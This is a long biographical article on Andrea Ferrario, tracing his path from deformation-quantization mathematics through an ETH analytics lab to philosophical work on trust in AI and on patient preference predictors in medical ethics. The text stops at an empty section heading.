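# Andrea Ferrario: from mathematics and data analytics to the philosophy of trust in AI

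## Physics, mathematics and consulting, 2005 to 2017

Andrea Ferrario is a philosopher of artificial intelligence who came to the subject from physics and mathematics. He writes mostly about what trust in AI systems is, when people have good reason for it, and what should follow when a system is hard to inspect. Many of his examples come from medicine. He works at the University of Zurich and also leads a research line on the epistemology and ethics of AI at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, according to IDSIA's page *Responsible AI and Society*. The dates below come from his University of Zurich biography.

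- 2005: master's degree in physics, University of Milan
- 2012: doctorate in mathematics, ETH Zurich
- the five years after the doctorate: consultant in data and analytics for financial services
- 2018 to 2023: scientific director of the Mobiliar Lab for Analytics at ETH Zurich
- since 2024: senior research associate at the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine

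Most of Ferrario's later work concerns reliance, trust and trustworthiness, which everyday speech tends to conflate. Reliance is acting on what a person or system delivers, whatever one believes about it. Trust is a form of reliance that involves something more, though philosophers disagree about what. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that make a person or system worth trusting, whether or not anyone does. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review Ferrario co-wrote, lists reliability, robustness and transparency among those properties for AI systems.

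Someone who sits on a stool relies on it to hold their weight. Its sound joints make it worth relying on, whether or not anyone is sitting there. The philosopher Annette Baier thought that the sitter does not also trust the stool. Her reason, which *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) discusses, is that a sitter who lands on the floor may be hurt and annoyed but will not feel betrayed, because nobody thinks a stool has intentions. Ferrario looks elsewhere for what trust adds to reliance. He and the philosopher Michele Loi, a frequent co-author, start from the intuition that to trust is to be willing to rely on something with little or no monitoring (Ferrario and Loi 2022). On that reading, someone who sits down without checking the stool trusts it more than someone who tests its legs first, though both rely on it.

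The disagreement matters because it affects whether people can be said to trust machines. Trusting software is a confused idea, or at best a figure of speech, if trust requires a party who could betray us, but people do it routinely if trust only requires giving up some checking. The question was still open when *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reviewed it. One position in that review holds that trust in an artefact is a category mistake because only persons can be genuinely trusted.

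### The doctorate and its subject

Ferrario left Milan for ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology, and moved from physics to mathematics. Giovanni Felder supervised his thesis, "A-infinity Bimodules in Deformation Quantization", according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Andrea Ferrario*. The change of field was smaller than it sounds, because Felder works on the border between the two and deformation quantization is a topic from quantum mechanics that mathematicians have taken up.

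In classical mechanics, a particle on a line has a position x and a momentum p, and any other measurable quantity, such as its energy, is a function of those two numbers. These functions can be multiplied in either order, so xp equals px. In quantum mechanics the order matters, and xp minus px equals iħ, where i is the square root of −1 and ħ is a very small constant of nature. The standard textbook approach gets this result by replacing functions with operators, while deformation quantization keeps the functions and changes how they are multiplied. Moshayedi (2022), in *Kontsevich's Deformation Quantization and Quantum Field Theory*, traces the subject to an attempt to understand this change from a commutative classical algebra to a non-commutative quantum one.

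The new product, written with a star, begins with the old one and adds corrections in powers of ħ:

f⋆g = fg + ħB₁(f,g) + ħ²B₂(f,g) + …

Each B combines derivatives of f and g. Set ħ to zero and the ordinary product comes back. The first correction is, up to a constant factor, the Poisson bracket {f,g}, the operation that in classical mechanics determines how quantities change over time. For position and momentum, {x,p} = 1. With the factor i/2 that physicists put in front of the bracket, x⋆p = xp + iħ/2. Swapping the order flips the bracket's sign, so p⋆x = xp − iħ/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

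x⋆p − p⋆x = iħ,

which is the quantum rule. The later corrections vanish here because x and p have no second derivatives. For squares they survive: x²⋆p² = x²p² + 2iħxp − ħ²/2. The series need not converge to anything. In the *formal* version of the theory, as nLab's entry *formal deformation quantization* explains, ħ is really infinitesimal.

The subject is hard because the product must be associative, so (f⋆g)⋆h and f⋆(g⋆h) have to agree at every power of ħ. When the bracket has constant coefficients, as it does for x and p, physicists have had a formula since the 1940s, the Moyal product. When the coefficients vary from point to point, nobody knew in general whether a suitable product existed until Maxim Kontsevich wrote one down in 1997, as a sum over graphs. Beentjes (2012), in *An introduction to deformation quantization after Kontsevich*, applies this formula to the constant case and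 recovers the Moyal product. Beentjes also likens the graphs to Feynman diagrams, the pictures physicists use to organise calculations in quantum field theory. Felder and Alberto Cattaneo had explained this likeness by showing that Kontsevich's product comes from the Feynman diagrams of one particular theory, the Poisson sigma model. Ferrario, as Felder's student, continued from their result.

### Branes and bimodules

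The fields of the Poisson sigma model are maps from a disk into a space with a Poisson bracket. Each map must send the edge of the disk into a specified region of that space, called a brane. Cattaneo and Felder had treated the cases where the edge may land anywhere and where it is confined to a single brane. In *Poisson Sigma Model with Branes and Hyperelliptic Riemann Surfaces*, Ferrario (2007) divided the edge into n pieces and gave each its own brane, which turns the disk into a polygon with n sides.

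Every calculation in this setting requires the propagator, the factor that each line of a Feynman diagram contributes. It depends on the two points that the line joins, and it has to vanish when a point reaches certain sides of the polygon. Ferrario constructed it with mirror charges, a method he thanks Felder for showing him. In electrostatics, an imaginary opposite charge behind a wall makes the potential vanish along the wall. With two branes the polygon is a corner, where a point has three mirror images, and the formula contains four simple factors. With three branes it is a strip closed at one end. The long sides act like facing mirrors and produce an infinite row of images, which combine into sine functions.

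For four or more branes, elementary functions are not enough, so Ferrario used theta functions, which play a role on surfaces with holes similar to that of sines on a strip. For 2g + 2 branes the surface has g holes, so four branes need a surface shaped like a ring doughnut. The propagator also gains g extra contributions from zero modes, which are solutions that remain when all interaction is switched off. (An odd number of branes from five upwards reduces to the even number below it.) Ferrario presented the paper, which is largely a toolkit, as an introduction. The next task he named was to use its formulas to study the algebra of several branes in terms of "A∞ bimodules", the objects that later gave his thesis its title.

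He took up that task with Felder, Carlo Rossi and Damien Calaque, a former doctoral student of Felder's (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Giovanni Felder*). *Bimodules and Branes in Deformation Quantization* (Calaque, Felder and colleagues, 2009) considers only two branes, both of the simplest kind, flat subspaces U and V of a vector space X. Each brane has its own algebra, and their intersection carries a bimodule, a space on which one algebra acts from the left and the other from the right. In an A∞-bimodule (read "A-infinity"), associativity may fail, provided that an operation with more inputs makes up for the failure, a further operation makes up for what is still missing, and so on without end.

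Suppose that one brane is a single point and the other is all of X. The whole space contributes the algebra of polynomials, whose variables commute. The point contributes the exterior algebra, where swapping two variables changes the sign of their product (θ₁θ₂ = −θ₂θ₁), so each variable squares to zero. The bimodule between the two is one-dimensional, a copy of the numbers, but it has infinitely many non-trivial operations. If X is one-dimensional, there is one operation for every whole number j, which takes j copies of θ and the power xʲ and returns 1.

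The main result of Calaque and colleagues is a version of Kontsevich's formality theorem for this arrangement of two subspaces. Kontsevich's original theorem implies that every Poisson bracket yields a star product. He proved that the large structure formed by all possible deformations of a product is equivalent, for the purposes of deformation, to the far simpler structure that contains Poisson brackets. In the version for two subspaces, a single Poisson bracket on X deforms both algebras and the bimodule between them, and the three deformations are compatible.

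That settled Boris Shoikhet's question of whether the polynomial algebra and the exterior algebra stay Koszul dual after Kontsevich's quantization when the Poisson bracket is quadratic. Koszul duality means, roughly, that the defining relations of either algebra determine those of the other. For example, on a plane with coordinates x and y and the bracket {x,y} = xy, quantization turns the rule xy = yx into x⋆y = q y⋆x, where q is a power series in ħ that starts with 1. Quantizing the exterior algebra separately gives θ₂⋆θ₁ = −q′ θ₁⋆θ₂, with its own series q′. The two new algebras are dual only if q and q′ are equal, which the separate calculations don't make evident. Shoikhet had already proved that duality survives in Dmitry Tamarkin's construction of the star product, and Calaque and colleagues showed that it also survives in Kontsevich's.

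The proof uses the bimodule. Before any deformation, each of the two algebras is equivalent to the full collection of operations on the bimodule that are compatible with the other algebra's action. This property still holds after the deformation, and for quadratic brackets it reduces to Koszul duality. Outside the quadratic case, an obstruction called curvature can appear, and then the deformed polynomials no longer properly act on the one-dimensional space. Thomas Willwacher had constructed a five-dimensional example in which no choice of deformation fixes this. For quadratic brackets the curvature is zero, so the answer to Shoikhet holds. *Compositio Mathematica* published the 56-page article by Calaque and colleagues in 2011.

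The four had conjectured that their bimodule, with its infinite list of operations, is an unfamiliar form of the Koszul complex, a standard algebraic tool that is much bigger but has simpler operations. Ferrario, Rossi and Willwacher proved this in *A Note on the Koszul Complex in Deformation Quantization* (2010) by placing a third bimodule between the two and checking that each of the connecting maps preserves the essential information. Ferrario and his coauthors report that two other mathematicians, Bernhard Keller and Anton Khoroshkin, had each pointed out that the result ought to follow from the earlier paper by general arguments, but add that they knew of no rigorous proof along those lines. *Deformation quantization with generators and relations* (2009) also reuses the bimodule's construction and deformation, to pursue another idea of Shoikhet's, that one can describe Kontsevich's deformed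 algebra by listing generators and the relations between them.

Another mathematical preprint, "Deformation Quantization of A-infinity Equivalences", dates from June 2012, the year of his doctorate. It is the last work in this field listed under his name in MaRDI's *List of research outcomes*, a catalogue of mathematical research. The later entries, from 2019 on, are papers on tadpole nerve circuits and on hearing that seem to be by someone else with the same name. SUPSI, the university of applied sciences to which his Lugano institute partly belongs, also employs a senior researcher in sustainable production systems called Andrea Ferrario, according to its page *Andrea Ferrario*, who appears to be a third person.

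The evidence that the mathematician and the philosopher are the same person is much stronger. His Zurich biography covers both careers. The record *Ferrario, Andrea* in IxTheo, a bibliographic database for theology, describes the holder of his ORCID (a researcher's identification number) as a mathematician and physicist, and lists Loi and the medical ethicist Nikola Biller-Andorno among his co-authors. On PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, Ferrario still lists algebra as an area of specialization, alongside the philosophy of artificial intelligence.

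### Consulting in financial services

After his doctorate, Ferrario left academic research and spent five years as a data and analytics consultant for financial services. This is the least documented part of his career. His University of Zurich biography covers it in one sentence, without mentioning an employer, client or project, so it does not show whether he built predictive models himself, advised firms that used them, or did both. He returned to ETH in 2018 to run a laboratory for applied analytics.

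## Directing an analytics laboratory and first work on trust, 2018 to 2023

### The Mobiliar Lab for Analytics

When Ferrario returned to ETH, he joined the Mobiliar Lab for Analytics, which depends on funding from Die Mobiliar, a Swiss cooperative insurer. Die Mobiliar founded the lab with ETH in 2013, according to the company's *Unternehmerische und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung* (2021), the social responsibility chapter of its annual report. The lab studies how people deal with digital services, and ETH Zurich describes its work as a combination of data, behavioural and computer science. In 2020 the lab's researchers were testing Leo, a chatbot at the insurer's call centre, and their first results showed that Leo's style of communication affected how much users trusted it.

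Ferrario was the lab's scientific director, and Erika Meins, a die Mobiliar employee, was its director. An older University of Zurich profile also lists Ferrario as a postdoctoral researcher at ETH. The best evidence of what he did at the lab is the contributions statement in a 2023 paper on work stress. He helped plan the study, choose its methods and obtain its funding, which was an ETH research grant. He also supervised the study and revised the text. Meins helped plan the study and handled project administration.

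Stress in offices was one of the lab's main subjects. In one experiment, researchers put people under pressure in a mock open-plan office and kept interrupting some of them. The interrupted participants released twice as much of the stress hormone cortisol, but the stress they reported stayed fairly low. That is a reason to measure stress as well as ask about it, and the lab began to develop an early-warning system. In *CTRL+ALT+RELAX*, Meins explains that mouse and keyboard activity can be enough to detect stress, since a stressed person moves the pointer more often and less precisely. In *One does not fit all*, Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025), with Ferrario as last-named author, tried to detect work stress outside the laboratory from mouse, keyboard and heart data.

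### What employees expected of stress software

Software like this monitors people while they work, so the lab asked employees what they would think of it. In *Investigating Employees’ Concerns and Wishes Regarding Digital Stress Management Interventions* (2023), Kerr, Naegelin and colleagues used value sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the human values a technology affects and build it accordingly. They found five such values in the literature: health and well-being, privacy, autonomy, identity and accountability. In August 2021 they ran an online survey of staff at a large, unnamed Swiss insurer.

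Each participant first watched one of two three-minute videos, chosen at random. Both presented an app that teaches relaxation and other ways of coping with stress. In one video, the app also monitored its user, using machine learning to estimate stress from data such as heartbeat, typing and mouse movements and to decide when to suggest an exercise. The analysis included 170 of the 241 people who completed the questionnaire, 100 who had seen the video with monitoring and 70 who had seen the other. Most of the rest had failed a question about what the app in their video would do.

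Monitoring made people more worried about privacy. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median concern was 4.33 with monitoring and 2.83 without it. Concern about accountability was also higher, at 2.67 against 2.33. Both differences are statistically significant, though small by the effect-size measure Kerr and her colleagues used. The comparison is less secure because the video without monitoring never said that the app did no monitoring, and the team tried to exclude any viewers who assumed that it did. If people who assume monitoring unprompted also worry more about privacy, excluding them exaggerates the gap.

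The strongest concern, with an average of 4.19, was that the app itself would add to people's stress. Employees under severe stress had a median of 5.33, against 4.00 for those with normal levels, but only 15 of the 170 participants were severely stressed. In the free comments, one person recommended a "digital detox" instead, and another would rather resign than use the app. However, according to Meins, 64 per cent of participants were interested in using digital stress management.

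Kerr and colleagues recommended processing data on the user's own device where possible, letting users switch the monitoring off, and offering a non-digital alternative to those who prefer it. They were somewhat surprised that users wanted to know which data had triggered a prompt but cared less about how the model reached its result. These are the expectations of people at one company who had watched a video, and they might change after a month with a working app.

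### Loi, Viganò and the incremental model of trust

Ferrario also worked on philosophy with Eleonora Viganò, who co-wrote the stress study, and with Michele Loi. Both are philosophers who specialise in ethics. In 2019 they held posts at the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative and at its Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, which Ferrario joined five years later. They were also working on a European project about values in cybersecurity.

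Ferrario, Loi and Viganò wanted an account of trust that would fit both people and machines. Some philosophers hold that trusting someone is, at least in part, believing that they are trustworthy. Others think trust needs no such belief and is an intention or disposition to rely on someone. *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2019, in print 2020) keeps both ideas in a layered model. In each layer, a person X relies on Y, a person or a system, to perform an action that serves one of X's goals. They use "control" to mean gathering or processing further information about whether Y is reliable.

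- Simple trust: X is willing to rely on Y, and plans to do so without control.
- Reflective trust: X believes that Y is trustworthy, meaning that Y has properties that are objective reasons for X to rely on it without control.
- Paradigmatic trust: X has both simple and reflective trust in Y.

Suppose a hospital doctor uses a system that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. On a busy night she accepts its results without looking at the images. She has no opinion about whether it deserves this, so she has only simple trust. Later she reads a study of the system's accuracy and concludes that she could safely use it unchecked, but she still examines every image out of habit. Now her trust is only reflective. When she stops checking and still believes that the system is good enough, her trust is paradigmatic. Her earlier checks don't rule this out, because the definition only requires her to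 stop from now on.

Her belief may be wrong, for instance if the study tested the system on very different patients. Reflective trust requires only that she holds the belief, and it is as strong as her confidence in that belief. Trust also depends on the goal. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of Diana, a data scientist who helped to build a company's prediction system. She has good grounds for believing that it predicts reliably, but she can't judge whether it serves the company's wider business aims, so for that goal she has simple trust at most.

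The model does not require Y to have motives or feelings, so it can cover machines. It also covers small children, who seem to trust their parents before they can have any belief about trustworthiness. The drawback is that simple trust can look a lot like resignation. The doctor on the night shift may have had no time to do anything else, and the paper lists time pressure among the causes of simple trust. In the model, the only difference between her and someone who has to rely on the system is that she is "willing" to do so.

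The definition of trustworthiness also has an odd consequence, which the three authors accept. A family deep in debt that urgently needs childcare may have good reason to rely on a babysitter they know nothing about. She is then trustworthy for them, though not for a family with other options. Similarly, a cheap and inaccurate AI system can be trustworthy for a company with no better option. Ferrario and colleagues call this relative trustworthiness and conclude that it is not a meaningful moral goal for developers. It is often better to give people more options, even if they then lose their reason to trust the system they have now.

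### The exchange with Hatherley

The philosopher Joshua Hatherley had reached a different conclusion about machines in "Limits of trust in medical AI". When we trust a person, their motives usually matter to us. For example, we expect a doctor to act out of concern for the patient. Hatherley argued that if trust in medical AI has to meet the same standard, it is not appropriate to trust these systems. Doctors can still rely on them, as they do on thermometers.

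Ferrario and his co-authors replied in 2021 with "Trust does not need to be human" in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In the abstract on PhilPeople, they argue that one can speak of trust in medical AI if one does not start by assuming that trust only holds between people. Under the incremental model, which does not make that assumption, a doctor who uses the X-ray system and checks each result relies on it. If she is willing to stop checking, she also trusts it, whether or not the system cares about anything.

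This answers the charge that trust in a machine makes no sense. Relying on a system differs from trusting it, and the difference shows in what the doctor does. But Hatherley claimed only that if trust requires the right motives, today's medical AI does not qualify for it. The reply denies that trust requires such motives, which does not refute that conditional claim. Both sides could agree on every fact about the doctor and the system and disagree only about which attitude to call trust.

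Some of Hatherley's concerns also remain if trust is redefined. A patient can feel betrayed by a careless doctor and demand an explanation from her, but the X-ray system can't owe anyone an explanation, although its makers can. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had similarly argued in 2019 that current AI has no moral obligations, but that developers may have obligations to the people who trust their products. The reply is most useful for the narrower, practical question of when a doctor may stop checking. That depends on error rates and on what an error would do to the patient, not on motives.

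### Design publicity

The doctor needs to know something about the system to decide whether to stop checking, but many machine-learning models are opaque. A common remedy is to explain single outputs after the fact. One such explanation, called a counterfactual, describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, a bank's model that refused a loan would have approved it if the applicant had earned 5,000 francs more.

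In "Transparency as design publicity", which came out online in 2020, Ferrario and his co-authors objected that such explanations oversimplify the model and can mislead the public about its "normative features", meaning the value judgements built into it, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. They proposed a form of transparency called design publicity, which also covers what a model is for and why that goal is justified.

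To illustrate the difference, suppose a hospital decides which patients get extra care using a model trained to predict how much each patient will cost. A patient who is turned down learns that two more hospital visits last year would have changed the result. That may be true, but it doesn't reveal that the model ranks patients by cost, when most of them would expect it to rank by need. Someone who knows the model's goal can object to it on behalf of every patient.

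Explanations of single outputs also go out of date, usually sooner than the goal does. As Ferrario and colleagues had pointed out in 2019, developers retrain many models on new data, so the same patient may get a different result and explanation next month.

Ferrario applied the idea to medicine in a 2022 comment on a paper by Juan Durán, later a co-author of his, and Karin Jongsma. "Who is afraid of black box algorithms?" discusses two problems with opaque systems in medicine. The first is epistemic, namely whether a doctor can be justified in believing an output when nobody can follow how the system arrived at it. Durán and Jongsma draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. In their version, computational reliabilism, the doctor does not need to see inside the system if there is enough evidence that it is reliable. The second problem is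 ethical, because a justified belief about a diagnosis does not by itself justify acting on it.

In his comment, Ferrario proposes design publicity as a support for both the ethical and the epistemic justifications. It supports the ethical one because a doctor can hardly defend a treatment that follows from a goal she has never been told. It supports the epistemic one by giving outsiders a stated goal to test the system against. They still have to carry out the tests, and a developer who publishes an admirable goal may have built a model that fails to meet it. Design publicity also does not help a doctor who suspects that the system has gone wrong with a particular patient. She needs information about that single output, which the proposal was not meant to replace.

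### Trust as a quantity

In the incremental model, simple trust is either present or absent, but in practice people often check a little. The doctor might look at one X-ray in ten, and it seems natural to say that she trusts the system more than a colleague who looks at every second one. "How much do you trust me?", which Ferrario and his co-authors published in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2023, makes this idea into a mathematical theory. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the theory treats trust as a quantitative property of a relationship of reliance and ties its level to the cost of monitoring. Many philosophers have instead looked for a special ingredient that turns reliance into trust.

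A simple calculation shows why cost matters. Let p be the probability that the system is right, h the harm from an error and c the cost of checking one result. If a check catches every error, checking is worthwhile only when

c < (1 − p)h.

If one reading in 200 is wrong and each error causes the hospital ten hours of extra work, checking saves an average of three minutes per reading. A doctor who needs five minutes for each check would therefore do better not to check. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had already used a footnote on trust between artificial agents in the 2019 paper to suggest that assessing trustworthiness should include the cost of control and the harm from failure as well as the chance of success.

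The *Synthese* theory describes the link between trust and cost with two classes of functions. One includes the q-exponentials, a family that contains the ordinary exponential function as a special case:

exp_q(x) = [1 + (1 − q)x]^(1/(1 − q)).

As q approaches 1, this becomes eˣ. If trust is exp_q(−m), where m is the amount of resources someone uses for monitoring, in some unit, then someone who does no monitoring has trust 1. With q close to 1, trust falls to about 0.37 at m = 1 and is almost zero at m = 9. With q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + m), which gives 0.5 and 0.1 for the same amounts. So q controls how quickly trust falls as monitoring increases, and two people who monitor equally can have different levels of trust if their q differs.

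A measure based only on the effort put into checking would be flawed because it would give the highest score to the doctor on the night shift, who checks nothing because she has no time. Distinguishing her from a colleague who could easily check but doesn't bother requires knowing how hard it would have been for each of them to check, and whether each was willing to go without checking.

Game theorists have also modelled trust as reduced monitoring. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), two players repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each gains by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. Finding out what the other player did costs a small fee. A trusting player checks every round until the partner has cooperated often enough, then keeps cooperating but checks only occasionally. With 100 rounds, a threshold of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of checking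 after that, it makes about 19 checks instead of 100. Another player in the model exploits this by cooperating up to the threshold and then cheating. With the same numbers, it would cheat for about ten rounds on average before a check caught it. A theory that counted only the savings on monitoring would miss the trusting player's losses in those rounds.

### Twenty-four years of measurements

The lab's own experiments had instead measured trust by asking people to rate it. In the stress study, participants' trust in the app averaged 4.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. It isn't obvious how this rating relates to any of the definitions above. A participant who had only watched a video had no chance to check the app or to stop checking it, so the rating is closer to reflective trust than to simple trust.

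Michaela Benk, a researcher at the lab who also co-wrote the stress study, worked with Ferrario on this measurement problem. In a 2022 paper with Suzanne Tolmeijer and Florian von Wangenheim, they proposed value sensitive design as a guide to measuring trust in AI. Their review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* followed in 2023 and appeared in the journal *AI and Society* in 2025. It combines a content analysis of the studies themselves with a bibliometric analysis, which uses publication and citation data to map a field, for example by showing which papers researchers cite together.

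The review's abstract on PhilPeople calls for researchers to coordinate their empirical work and agree on a way forward, and its subtitle refers to "overlooked issues". Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had complained in 2019 that every discipline had its own definition of trust. This is a serious problem for experiments. If one team records how often people follow a system's advice and another asks people how much they trust it, the results can differ without contradicting each other, and their average would mean very little.

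By the time the review came out in print, Ferrario had left the lab for the University of Zurich. There he continued the work he had begun during these years on predicting patients' treatment preferences.

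## Medical ethics and language models at the University of Zurich

Ferrario joined the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine as a senior research associate in 2024. He had been writing with its director, Nikola Biller-Andorno, since at least August 2020, when they and colleagues posted the preprint *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* during his years at ETH. Biller-Andorno has doctorates in medicine and philosophy and is interested in how digital tools might strengthen patients' voices. Sophie Gloeckler, another researcher at the institute, later joined Ferrario and Biller-Andorno to work on goals of care, meaning what a patient wants treatment to achieve, such as a longer life or comfort. Ferrario's University of Zurich profile still lists the prediction of these goals among his subjects.

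### Deciding for someone who cannot decide

Suppose a woman of 50 collapses because a weak spot in an artery around her brain has burst. She is unconscious when she reaches hospital, and the doctors have to decide quickly whether to operate. If she survives, she may live independently again or need care for the rest of her life. Some people would want to take that chance and others would not, and she has never written down what she would want.

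Her condition, aneurysmal subarachnoid haemorrhage, affects about eight people in 100,000 each year, half of them under 55. Many have no advance directive, a record of their wishes about future treatment. The figures come from *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making* (2023), which Ferrario wrote with Gloeckler, Biller-Andorno and others. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that even existing directives often don't cover the situation that has arisen.

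In many countries, her husband is then supposed to say what she would have chosen, even if he would prefer something else for her. Ethicists call this substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about extending preference prediction to children, cites a systematic review in which relatives were wrong in roughly a third of cases. Such errors can have serious consequences. The timelines paper cites a study of patients who survived neurological intensive care but depended on others. Only 19 per cent of them would have agreed to the treatment if they had been able to decide and had known the outcome.

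### From resuscitation to goals of care

A patient preference predictor is an algorithm that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted to ask large numbers of people about their background, their values and the treatment they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then use the answers to estimate the wishes of a patient with similar characteristics.

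Biller-Andorno took up the idea as a fellow of the Collegium Helveticum, an institute for advanced study in Zurich. In *Up close and personal* (2021), she recalls that she was the only ethicist in her cohort and felt that people expected her to worry about AI and invoke grand theories. She decided to try designing a tool instead. Her group chose resuscitation because it is a yes-or-no decision that depends heavily on the patient's wishes, which doctors often don't know.

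It was less clear what the tool should predict. Biller-Andorno lists five candidates:

- the resuscitation status that the patient had
- the status the patient would have wanted
- the status that patient and doctor would probably have agreed on together
- whether doctors would in fact attempt resuscitation
- the status that would be best for the patient, given the likely outcomes

The choice matters because a model trained on hospital files, for instance, would learn from whatever doctors had entered, including decisions nobody had discussed with the patient. The group's own design required data on which outcomes people would find acceptable, which hospitals were only beginning to collect.

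The group also interviewed healthcare professionals at a university hospital. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno designed the study together and are joint first authors of the journal version, *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*, which appeared in print in 2022. The interviews suggested that clinicians often make these decisions under time pressure, with too little knowledge of what patients want, and that personal bias affects their decisions. Clinicians were also quite open to AI support. This surprised the researchers, because lay people and academics had typically responded to the project by saying that AI should not be involved in life-and-death decisions. However, the clinicians were considering a hypothetical tool, so their openness is weak evidence that they would use a real one, or use it well.

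Ferrario, Gloeckler and Biller-Andorno then moved from this single decision to the overall aim of a patient's treatment. Their paper *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* appeared online in November 2022 and in print in 2023. They summarised it in a blog post, *It takes a village to build a good algorithm* (2022). They propose a system for intensive care that would predict an individual patient's preferred goals of care in real time and for specific outcomes. The system would need the patient's current prognosis and evidence about which outcomes she would accept. Its output would help clinicians and relatives decide, but would not replace them.

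The tool is intended for patients who cannot decide for themselves and have no directive or relative to convey their wishes reliably. As a safeguard, Biller-Andorno and colleagues want developers to treat it as part of a socio-technical system, designing and evaluating it together with the people who would use it. They want the team to include clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and designers, as well as patients and people who have had to decide for someone else. The resuscitation paper had also set conceptual, methodological and procedural preconditions for any further development. One conceptual precondition would be settling which of the five candidates to predict.

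### The case over two weeks

The woman with the burst artery needs a series of decisions. *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making* identifies six points, most of them in the first two weeks, at which her wishes matter:

1. immediately after the bleed, whether to give emergency aid and take her to hospital
2. after the diagnosis, whether to secure the source of the bleeding or provide only palliative care
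3. around day 3, if she has not woken, whether to monitor her brain with an invasive procedure
4. whenever a new complication occurs, whether to intervene again
5. around day 14, whether to begin long-term life-sustaining treatment
6. once she is stable, where she should go next and what care she would want in a future emergency

The paper does not test a predictor, but the timeline shows when one might help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predictor gives a 90 per cent chance that she would accept treatment if it left her independent and a 20 per cent chance if it left her dependent on care. On the first day, her doctors think that she has a 60 per cent chance of living independently if she survives. Leaving death aside, the probability that she would find the treatment acceptable in view of its result is

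0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

By day 14 she has recovered little, and the doctors put her chance of independence at 10 per cent. The probability is now

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

Her values are the same, but her prognosis has changed. A tool that gave one general answer, such as "would want life-prolonging treatment", would miss this.

The figure of 0.27 is an estimate of how likely she is to accept the result, and it still doesn't determine what the doctors should do. She might have wanted to take a one-in-ten chance of independence anyway. Her husband may remember what she said when her own mother moved into a nursing home. The doctors could sensibly treat the prediction as a reason to ask him before they start long-term treatment.

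### AI paternalism and the role of relatives

The proposal drew several commentaries in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. *For the sake of multifacetedness* argues that preference predictors should not be for next of kin. The case shows one reason to agree. If the husband sees the 0.27 figure before anyone asks him about his wife, he may decide the nursing-home remark is not worth mentioning, or remember it differently. The doctors would then lose an independent source of information and might mistake his agreement for confirmation.

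Other critics worried about AI paternalism, in which a system overrides patients' wishes for their own supposed good, and called for safeguards before any clinical use. *What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* challenges one of the authors' arguments for using predictors, that relatives have a biased view of what the patient wants. If bias is a reason to prefer an algorithm to the husband, the commentary argues, it could also be a reason to override wishes that the patient herself has thought through, possibly even while she is still competent. The commentary does not advocate this, but warns that the authors' argument reopens the debate about paternalism.

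*AI knows best?* replied to the commentaries in February 2023. Its abstract on PhilPeople identifies three main themes in them, the first being AI paternalism, and describes the aim as designing systems that assist clinicians and next of kin. A system that only assists cannot overrule anyone, but doctors might still rely on its prediction to avoid delicate conversations with overwhelmed families, a less obvious problem that Biller-Andorno had raised in 2021.

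A better answer to the argument about bias is to use the tool only for patients whose wishes nobody knows, since there is then no considered preference to override. This protection would disappear if hospitals also used the tool for patients who had left clear instructions.

### Why no hospital uses a predictor

Critics often complain that the original predictor judges patients by the preferences of people like them. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version based on the individual. It would be a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, further trained on material such as the patient's social media posts. Ferrario's comment "The Patient Preference Predictor: A Timely Boost for Personalized Medicine" appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* the same year.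 As its title suggests, it is favourable. According to PhilPeople, it opens with a vision of medicine as "predictive, preventive, personalized, and participatory".

By 2025 he was more critical of how the field was developing. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) describe a race towards ever more personalised predictors, none of which had reached clinical practice 18 years after the first proposal. They blame a "substitutive design fallacy", in which researchers conceived of predictors as complicated copies of advance directives. The predictors therefore inherited the weaknesses of advance directives, which give a few general preferences whatever the setting, the timing or the people involved.

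The abstract of *Ethics of the algorithmic prediction of goal of care preferences* had attributed the lack of working examples to the absence of a structured approach to epistemological, ethical and pragmatic challenges. The 2025 paper, which Biller-Andorno also co-wrote, instead says that the failure does not stem from the epistemic, ethical or clinical challenges that researchers had debated.

The new explanation fits the case of the burst artery, where a single general answer on day 1 would be of little use on day 14. But it is hard to test while no predictor is in use, and the shortage of data about which outcomes people would accept may matter just as much. In 2021, Biller-Andorno hoped to build a pilot version but acknowledged that it might turn out to be a simple statistical score or fail.

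### Useful but not expert

Hospitals could also use an LLM to think through an ethical problem, without asking it to predict anyone's wishes. Ferrario and Biller-Andorno discussed this use in "Large language models in medical ethics: useful but not expert" (2024), a response to a study in which Balas and colleagues gave GPT-4 medical ethics cases. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, the model could identify and articulate complex ethical issues but was less able to capture the depth of real dilemmas.

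That is enough to be useful in a case like the burst artery, where a model could quickly list considerations such as the burden of further surgery and the reliability of the husband's account, and an ethics committee could use the list to check whether it had overlooked any. Ferrario does not call such a model an expert because he argues, more generally, that AI systems lack genuine understanding and traits such as conscientiousness. LLMs have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the finding about depth may be out of date. Better test scores alone would not refute the argument about expertise, since it does not depend on them.

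### Social misattribution

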